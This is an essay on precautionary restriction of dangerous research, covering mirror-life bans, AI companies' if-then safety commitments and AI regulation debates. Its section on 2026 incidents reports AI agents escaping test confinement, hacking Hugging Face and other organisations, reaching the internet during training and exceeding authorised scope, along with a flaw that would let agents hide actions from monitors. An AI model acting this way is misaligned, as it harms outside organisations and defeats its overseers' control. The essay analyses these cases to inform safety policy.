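In a 2025 essay, *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, John Evans and four colleagues proposed using such milestones. Two replies, published in Issues in Science and Technology under the title *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, describe the proposal as a series of lines where researchers stop and deliberate before going further. This would let useful work continue until it came close to mirror life and would bring in outside experts early.

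In her reply, Kate Adamala, the first author of the 2024 warning, supports the proposal from experience. She used to work on one part of the mirror-cell problem and did not see the danger, because she had no training in ecology or medicine. She changed her mind after people with other expertise showed her the evidence. She thinks science was lucky to catch the problem in time and should not rely on luck again.

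Gerald Epstein of RAND, who also worked on its strategy, wrote the other reply. He considers the procedure excellent for legitimate researchers but worries about people who would ignore it. He argues that society can limit the harm rule-breakers do with other dangerous technologies, for instance by treating victims or cleaning up the environment, but may not be able to do so with mirror life. In his view, groups that want to cause such harm cannot do the long and expensive foundational research by themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". He wants a firebreak, a zone of prohibited research wide enough that nobody could cross it without help. He admits this might sacrifice useful science.

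Suppose legitimate laboratories stop one step short of creating a mirror bacterium and publish everything up to that point. A malicious group would then need to complete only one step, whereas it would need to complete five if the laboratories had stopped five steps short. If the group had a 30% chance of completing each step, its chance of success would fall from 30% to about 0.2%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and each would become easier as general technology improved, so Adamala and colleagues recommend reviewing the limits regularly.

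The dispute is partly about where along the path the benefits lie.

| Stage | Main use apart from mirror life | Where opinion stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual mirror proteins, DNA and RNA | Drugs, diagnostic probes and research tools | Broad support for continuing |
| Synthetic cells of normal handedness | Basic biology | Adamala and colleagues want most of this work to continue |
| Mirror ribosome | Making mirror proteins more easily | Disputed |
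| Mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | Little beyond building a mirror cell | Adamala and colleagues want to prevent both |
| Mirror bacterium | Making mirror molecules, which chemists can already do in other ways | Broad opposition |

The mirror ribosome is the hardest stage to judge. At the National Academies' workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line. Biologists can already make proteins outside cells with a mixture of purified parts called a PURE system. If a mirror version could copy all its own parts, someone might enclose it in a membrane and have something close to a mirror cell. Joel Schneider, another participant, thought significant technical hurdles might still remain between a mirror ribosome and a self-replicating organism.

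Chemists who make mirror molecules have the most to lose from an early restriction on research. In 2022, Ting Zhu and a colleague in China described a mirror enzyme that could make the long RNA strands a mirror ribosome needs. A ban on mirror ribosomes would block the most obvious next step. Some workshop participants considered mirror molecules very promising and not very risky, and one, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

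Past bans justify some of the chemists' concern. Charo recalled that bans on human cloning in the 1990s often also covered laboratory work unrelated to making a baby. Restrictions on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often included embryos, because lawmakers defined a fetus as beginning with a fertilised egg. A law against "mirror biology" could do similar damage, but a law against making a complete mirror genome would be much less likely to, because few drug developers would ever need to make one.

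Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, who wrote the essay on decision points with three others, also signed the 2024 warning, so it is possible to support both decision points and a ban on mirror organisms. The two approaches can work together if the final stages are closed to everyone and researchers have to justify each step towards them. The Singapore organisers recommend something similar, with scrutiny that increases as research combines the necessary capabilities.

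### The price of a ban

A ban limited to mirror bacteria would sacrifice little. No industry would have to close, and mirror biology is a tiny part of synthetic biology. The clearest benefit of mirror bacteria would be making mirror molecules for medicine, but chemists can already make these by other means. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, is built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids and reached the market without any mirror organism. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid.

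The comparison also works without a precise estimate of the danger. Let *p* be the chance that a mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe, *e* the chance that it gets out or someone releases a copy, *L* the loss if a dangerous one does, and *B* the benefit of having mirror bacteria if they turn out to be safe. Creating one is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *e* × *L*.

Suppose that *L* is one billion deaths, *p* is 10% and *e* is 1%. The expected loss is one million deaths, so the benefit would have to be worth about 1.1 million lives. A sceptic who thinks *p* is 1% and *e* is 0.1% would still need a benefit worth about 10,000 lives. It is hard to see where a benefit that large would come from if there are other ways to make the molecules.

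The same arithmetic is less favourable to a very wide firebreak. Suppose a ban on mirror ribosomes reduced the chance of a malicious release from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With *p* at 10%, it would prevent 90,000 expected deaths. If mirror ribosomes were the only way to make medicines that would save 200,000 people, the ban would do more harm than good. A large enough estimate of *L*, such as human extinction, would reverse that result. Epstein's position is therefore strongest for people who take the possibility of extinction seriously, and weakest if a narrower ban would stop malicious groups almost as well.

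A ban on the organism may not stay easy if companies form around mirror cells and the technology becomes entrenched, as Collingridge warned. Cuéllar and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage before anyone tried to control them.

### Monitoring under a ban

Governments that have decided to prohibit mirror life still need monitoring to find out whether anyone is breaking the rules and whether the rules still cover the easiest way to create it, but they no longer need monitoring to decide whether to impose restrictions.

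Monitoring could well start with purchases. Adamala and colleagues suggest considering systems that track orders for mirror nucleosides and short strands of mirror DNA or RNA. Few people buy these materials, so tracking them should produce fewer false alarms than screening orders for ordinary DNA. Someone who made all the ingredients in-house would escape this check. But Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, which would also give others more chances to notice the attempt.

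Governments also need to monitor scientific progress. If someone found a way to convert a normal bacterium into a mirror one in stages, for instance, a ban on complete mirror genomes might no longer be enough. Monitoring can trigger action if governments agree beforehand which technical advances will lead to a new restriction or at least a review.

Detecting mirror life in the environment is a last resort. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that this may now be possible. But if a single mirror bacterium escaped and its descendants doubled once a day, there would be about a trillion after 40 days, weighing roughly a gram in total. A detector would be unlikely to find them by then unless it was very close to the source, and they could already have spread to many places.

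Adamala and colleagues doubt that mirror antibiotics, resistant crops or mirror viruses could stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems, because nobody could deploy them widely enough. Such measures might still protect some people and farms, and an early warning would give governments more time to use them. Developing detectors and drugs does not require a mirror bacterium, so this research can continue under the ban. Adamala and colleagues want it to be open and international, because a country that secretly prepared defences against mirror life might appear to be planning to create it.

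## Can AI companies commit in advance to restrict when evidence appears?

Nobody sells mirror bacteria, so companies lose almost nothing by promising not to make them. AI companies are in a harder position because the systems they sell may become dangerous as they improve. Several have made if-then commitments, promises to apply specific safeguards, or to halt, if tests reveal a specific capability. Development continues in the meantime, and the limits should tighten as evidence of danger comes in.

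Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and explained it the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would. The idea appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who doubt such capabilities will ever arrive can expect companies to have to do little beyond testing.

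### An example: advice on weapons

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of those want to use it to kill. A widely available model could give the same help to anyone. His commitment has four parts:

- **Trigger:** the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. He suggests a chance above 10%, for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
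- **Tests:** the developer checks regularly how close its models are to the trigger.
- **Safeguards:** even a determined user reliably fails to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.
- **Halt:** a developer that cannot provide these safeguards does not release or even store such a model. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

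If 20 such people each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. The commitment covers storage as well as release because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

The ideal test would give some novices the model and others only textbooks and a search engine, then measure how many in each group could make a weapon. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes.

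| Test | Expense | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices use the model's help on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | High, and slow | Whether the model gives useful practical help |
| A human expert plays the model's part, and researchers turn the conversations into test questions | High at first, then low | Where novices need an expert, and whether the model can answer at those points |
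| The model answers questions about chemistry and biology | Low | A poor score suggests that it could not replace an expert |

The cheapest tests are much easier than the dangerous task, so failing them is reassuring, but passing them does not prove that a model is dangerous. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes pairing each trigger with a "limit" test, the hardest one that anyone could run within a year or so. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making one. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume that the danger may well be real and act accordingly.

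He would reserve these commitments for dangers with a substantial likelihood of causing a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing one costing over $100 billion. He would exclude harms that society can contain after the first incidents. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks could improve their fraud detection before the losses became too large.

### What the tests can miss

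A commitment to restrict is only as precise as the description of what triggers it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's policy referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Anthropic's to a "substantially" increased risk. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model met any of these descriptions. This mattered little while models failed easy tests, because they fell far short of the descriptions on almost any interpretation.

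Easy tests stop being informative once most models pass them. Suppose that one model in 20 has the dangerous capability, and that 98% of those models pass an easy test.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

A developer learns a lot from either test result if harmless models rarely pass. But if 95% of them pass, nearly every model gets the same result, which barely changes the estimated chance of danger and so is almost useless for making decisions.

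METR ran into a related problem in 2026. It rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A company that had promised to act at 40 hours could not have used these tasks to tell whether a model had reached that level. METR's measure covers general ability rather than a particular danger, but tests of dangerous capabilities also can't measure further gains once models can do everything in them.

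Testers can also underestimate a model that would do better with different prompts, further training or more tools, or overestimate one that has memorised similar tasks. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when a model is near the trigger. If some measure of capability doubled every four months and the safeguards took a year to build, the developer would have to start building them at one eighth of the dangerous level. To set the buffer, the developer therefore has to forecast both how fast capability will grow and how long the safeguards will take to build.

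### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical capability, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

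OpenAI has repeatedly acted before it was sure that a model had reached the level it calls High. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it set out stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security. That December, it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

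This practice makes measurement errors less dangerous, because the company adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule the danger out. But OpenAI can add High-level safeguards and still sell the model, so these cases are weak evidence about whether the company would give up a product.

OpenAI's framework could require more at the Critical level, where it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives the cybersecurity definition of that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

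GPT-6 Astra was the first test of such a commitment. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical-level cyber capabilities in the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September.

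It released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. By 27 October, eight weeks after it first designated a model Critical, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, another Critical model with the protections built for Astra. Terra costs only $1 per million tokens (chunks of text) that it reads, and OpenAI gives entering invoices into accounting software as an example of a job for it.

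OpenAI can fairly say that the commitment worked, because Karnofsky's version requires a halt only if the safeguards are missing, and OpenAI says it had them. But OpenAI itself decided that they were good enough. According to Help Net Security, a halt at the Critical level lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work.

The rule had also changed since 2023. The original version, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, allowed further development only of models that scored High or below after mitigations. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, well over a year before it designated any model Critical, so that revision was not a response to a Critical designation. OpenAI announced another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August while it was still assessing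 Astra. Most of the changes it described then would make the framework stricter. Still, outsiders will find it hard to tell an improvement from an evasion when a company rewrites a rule while applying it.

### The incidents of 2026

That summer, models that OpenAI had not designated Critical broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards when some of the agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, escaped confinement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

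| Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face from 11 July | An alert reaches OpenAI on 19 July, and it makes the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI discloses its part on 21 July | OpenAI stops the tests, halts much tool use in research and later pauses some training for two weeks |
| A long-running OpenAI model takes unwanted actions during limited internal use | OpenAI notices during that use | 20 July | OpenAI pauses access, adds tests and monitoring, and restores limited access |
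| An OpenAI model reaches the internet during training on 20 September | Monitoring flags it within 15 minutes | Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days |

OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice the July problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know how significant the agents' activity was, and the tests resumed. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert.

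Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Google and Meta have also described cases since July in which models under test acted in ways their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of these models entered outside websites, so far without significant consequences. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that searches its records less thoroughly would find fewer incidents to report.

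Detection seems to have improved a great deal by September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI had used its investigation to get better at recognising this behaviour. The September incident is better evidence because it was new to the system, which still flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

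Monitoring at this level isn't cheap. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

### Planned and improvised responses

Some of these restrictions followed from rules that OpenAI had already published. The companies decided on others, sometimes after an incident and sometimes without one.

| Response | Did a prior commitment set it off? |
| --- | --- |
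| OpenAI's precautionary High classifications, 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| Extra monitoring and security for Astra, August | Yes, though OpenAI chose the details at the time |
| Pause in internal access to the long-running model, July | No |
| Halt to much tool use after the Hugging Face discovery, July | No |
| Two-week training pause and delay of the largest run, August | Partly, since OpenAI cited both Astra and Hugging Face |
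| Eleven-day training pause, September | Apparently not |
| Decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pause in releases and delay in training, November | No |

The August pause is hard to classify because the breach and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might be Critical came close together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insists the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI stopped much of its tool use immediately after the breach, more than two weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the breach would probably have led to some kind of pause even without Astra.

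The published thresholds did not cover the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. OpenAI used that model only for internal research, and its rule for High models applied to deployment. Its rule for Critical models did cover development, but Astra was the first model the company classified as Critical. The July agents had found and exploited flaws in several systems without human direction, which is close to the definition of Critical. Whether they met it depends on what counts as "many" systems and how well protected those systems must be.

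Capability tests would not have caught the failures of the long-running model either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed them. Karnofsky's triggers concern what a model *can* do, but OpenAI stopped in these cases because of what its models did. This is also why it could sell Terra, a Critical model, while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

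OpenAI turned part of its improvised response into a rule. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This trigger is much clearer than "meaningfully improved assistance". But it takes effect only after a model has started to misbehave, so it protects people only if the first bad act is survivable.

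The September pause also produced useful information. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models a route to the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses and resumed frontier training on 1 October without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents found no easy way to get out while hiding their activity from the monitors. Most pauses in pathogen research ended without a comparable finding. OpenAI's question was easier to answer because the company could attack its own defences repeatedly and learn from each small failure.

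An if-then commitment lets training continue until a test reveals a danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the reverse for the company's largest models. Developers would need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This comes close to the strong reading of the precautionary principle, because the developer must justify going ahead. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

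### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safety commitments. It dropped that promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer anticipated this and suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause, letting a company stop keeping its promise if a developer not following the same rules came close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements under certain conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase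 the overall risk of severe harm.

An escape clause makes each promise depend on everyone else's. If five developers could each take the lead, and each has an independent 90% chance of restraining itself, there is only a 59% chance that nobody gives the others a reason to use the clause. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead is weaker still. Even if every developer made it, it would bind at most one at a time, because only one can have such a lead, and in a close race it would bind nobody. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold against large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted regulation to replace them.

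Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but still opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but that promise depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders cannot check.

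Amodei also argues that Anthropic can improve the industry by competing at the front, since rivals copy its good practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he does not think the benefit of rivals copying them justifies a faster race. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place. This weakens the case for staying in front, although Amodei maintains that the example would be less powerful.

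Anthropic then paused some of its work without having pledged to do so. On 30 November it announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which the company is using to strengthen security and move staff to safety work. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and had new shareholders to satisfy, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

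This is evidence that companies can restrain themselves voluntarily despite competition. But the restraint was limited, since Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and could end the delay whenever it chose. Tahiti Infos reports that the company will reassess in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy on the pace of development by mid-January. If the policy states which findings would lengthen or end a delay, outsiders will be able to hold the company to those terms.

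### Checking from outside

Companies write most of these triggers, run most of the tests and decide whether their own safeguards are adequate. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI's 30-minute rule cannot work if no alert is raised. The company said that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

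## Should AI law begin with gathering evidence?

METR and Redwood could review OpenAI's systems because OpenAI gave them access. A law could require companies to give outsiders that access, or it could go further and limit what companies build. California came close to enacting such a law in 2024, SB 1047. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

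Much of the debate since then has been about that reason. Most participants admit that they know little about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what legislators should do in the meantime. Some would pass no new laws. Others would delay only restrictive laws, or would start with laws that make companies produce evidence. Others want to restrict development immediately.

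### Waiting as an option

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues against passing new AI laws now. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and applies Dixit and Pindyck's account of option value in business investment to regulation. A legislature that has not yet regulated AI can still do so once it sees where the problems are. Rinehart adds that existing law already applies to AI. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on it, and regulators can already use their powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

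An option is valuable only while its owner can still use it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, that it would cause a loss of 100, and that a rule costing 10 would prevent it. Passing the rule now has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10. Waiting a year to learn whether the danger is real, and passing the rule only if it is, has an expected value of 0.2 × 90 = 18 if the rule would still work by then. Acting now is better if the chance that it would still work is below about 56%. Rinehart's argument therefore depends on how quickly AI becomes hard to control, which he does not estimate. The analogy is also imperfect because a company that waits too long loses its own money, while much of the loss from a legislature's delay falls on the public.

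Rinehart briefly addresses existential risks, for which he thinks "detection is more important than prevention". But recalls and consumer protection mostly concern products people can buy, and OpenAI used the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in only for internal research. Regulators who detected a danger like that would have had no obvious power to use against it.

### How much evidence, and for which rules?

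*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), published five days before Newsom's veto, calls for a "high evidentiary standard" before legislators pass "highly committal" policy. It warns that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. It also calls on researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

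This position is narrower than Rinehart's. Bommasani and colleagues also call for more transparency, a way to detect dangerous capabilities early, and reports of harm after release. They suggest a registry of capable models and want a blueprint, similar to Karnofsky's if-then commitments, that matches possible findings to policy responses.

They do not say how high the standard should be. It ought to depend on how much harm would come from adopting an unnecessary rule and from failing to adopt a necessary one. If a rule imposes a burden of 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. If the burden is 50, the chance has to be above 50%. The phrase "highly committal" allows for this to some extent, but a legislator who demanded the same proof for a reporting form as for a ban would be making a serious mistake.

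Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to pass process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

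Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for such rules. For example, developers would have to register their most capable systems with the government and let independent experts assess the risks. They would also have to report serious incidents and how much computing power they use. By the researchers' count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals in February 2025. The United States and Britain had each met one, by setting up a government institute for AI.

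Their best argument is that without such rules, a legislature that waits for evidence is waiting partly for companies to volunteer it. Companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because an engineer's worried email can lose them a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about this. A company can also keep an embarrassing failure to itself. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

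Critics object that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. Both replies are reasonable, though the first applies less to small companies.

But none of the 15 goals stops anyone from building a model. Under the goal on shutdown procedures, for instance, developers need only document whether they have such procedures, so a developer with no way to shut down its model could comply by saying so.

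### Restricting before there is proof

People who want to restrict AI immediately think this kind of evidence may come too late. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe, and strong public support for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a book published the month before that humanity would not get a second try if it lost control of such a system.

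This is the argument against making a mirror bacterium, applied to AI. Casper and colleagues do not call for a ban, but one of their examples supports the argument. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. A long record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if the conditions for a disaster have not yet occurred.

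The argument is harder to win for AI than for mirror life, because many people already use AI and expect more from it. AI also fails in small ways that developers can study, as it did in the incidents of 2026. These failures can teach developers about similar but larger ones, but less about a system capable enough to hide what it is doing. The proposed condition for lifting the ban is also unclear, because nobody has defined how much agreement counts as a broad consensus.

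In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) share Amodei's concern that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. They also point out that powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, they called a treaty against frontier AI, or a moratorium on building data centres, politically unrealistic in the near future. That judgement may have been too pessimistic, since by November California's government was proposing a legal power to cap some AI research. However, no legislature has enacted anything close to a ban.

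### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if they need to. They call the proposal radical because governments would spend almost without limit on the preparation. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless can be worth paying for.

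They agree with Rinehart that rules are hard to undo and that governments predict technology badly. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they reject his conclusion because hiring experts, setting up secure ways to share information and designing legal powers take years, so a government that starts once the danger is plain will probably be late.

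They would have governments build several things early:

- **Information:** companies would publish their safety policies and give more sensitive details to a federal agency. Auditors would later check both, and the law would protect employees who report dangers.
- **Testing:** Congress would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, on a permanent legal footing and give it more money.
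- **Security:** governments would set standards to help companies stop thieves from taking model weights, since nobody can restrict a model that others have already copied.
- **Flexible rules:** some would take effect only when a stated condition occurred, and agencies could update definitions without a new law.

California's SB 1047 shows why definitions are a concern. The bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

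The reporting they want is light. They estimate that under a rule the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out stronger emergency powers. They consider quick executive action the obvious response to an AI system that escapes control or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, but fear that a government could use the same powers against its critics. They cite a dispute in which they believe the Department of War was already abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

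The fear of abuse is reasonable, but a plan without emergency powers is incomplete. Better information and more experts would help officials recognise an emergency sooner, but if the law did not let them stop anything, they would have to ask the company to stop, or wait for legislators. A narrow power with quick review by a court might let officials act while reducing the danger of abuse.

### Is the demand for evidence a way to delay?

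Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted in 2024 that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risk and opposed SB 1047. It interpreted their calls as implying that legislators should not act on such risks until they learned more.

Casper and colleagues compare these calls with earlier campaigns by industry. They present three quotations without attribution: one from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. All three say that the evidence is too weak to justify action, and it is hard to tell them apart. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped its campaign and later regretted it. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula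 for inaction and delay".

The similarity is uncomfortable, but people can use the same words for different reasons. By 1965 the American Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the demand for more proof came after strong evidence of harm. In 2024 nobody had comparably strong evidence about catastrophes from AI. The comparison is stronger on access to information, because tobacco and oil companies knew more about their products' dangers than they told the public, and AI companies learn about their models' behaviour long before anyone else does.

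A fairer test is whether people who ask for evidence support measures that would produce it, and whether they say what would change their minds. Bommasani and colleagues do well on this test, since they asked for transparency and a blueprint of responses. They did less well on disclosure. According to Casper and colleagues, the article did not mention that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. According to a later note, which gave no names, several authors had unlisted affiliations.

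California's next steps also count against the charge that demanding evidence simply delays regulation. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 article. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the group's "trust but verify" approach, and that September the state passed a law based on it, SB 53. The demand for evidence delayed legislation by about a year and led to a law for gathering evidence, but that law left out the vetoed bill's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement.

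A serious reply to the charge of delay is that badly founded rules also do harm. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from the pollution of other fuels. If that is even roughly right, caution can cause as many deaths as the accidents it is meant to prevent. But their example concerns rules that made reactors too expensive to build, so it has little bearing on a duty to report an accident.

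### Who supplies evidence to regulators?

Before American agencies make a rule, they generally have to invite comments from the public and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in these comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited.

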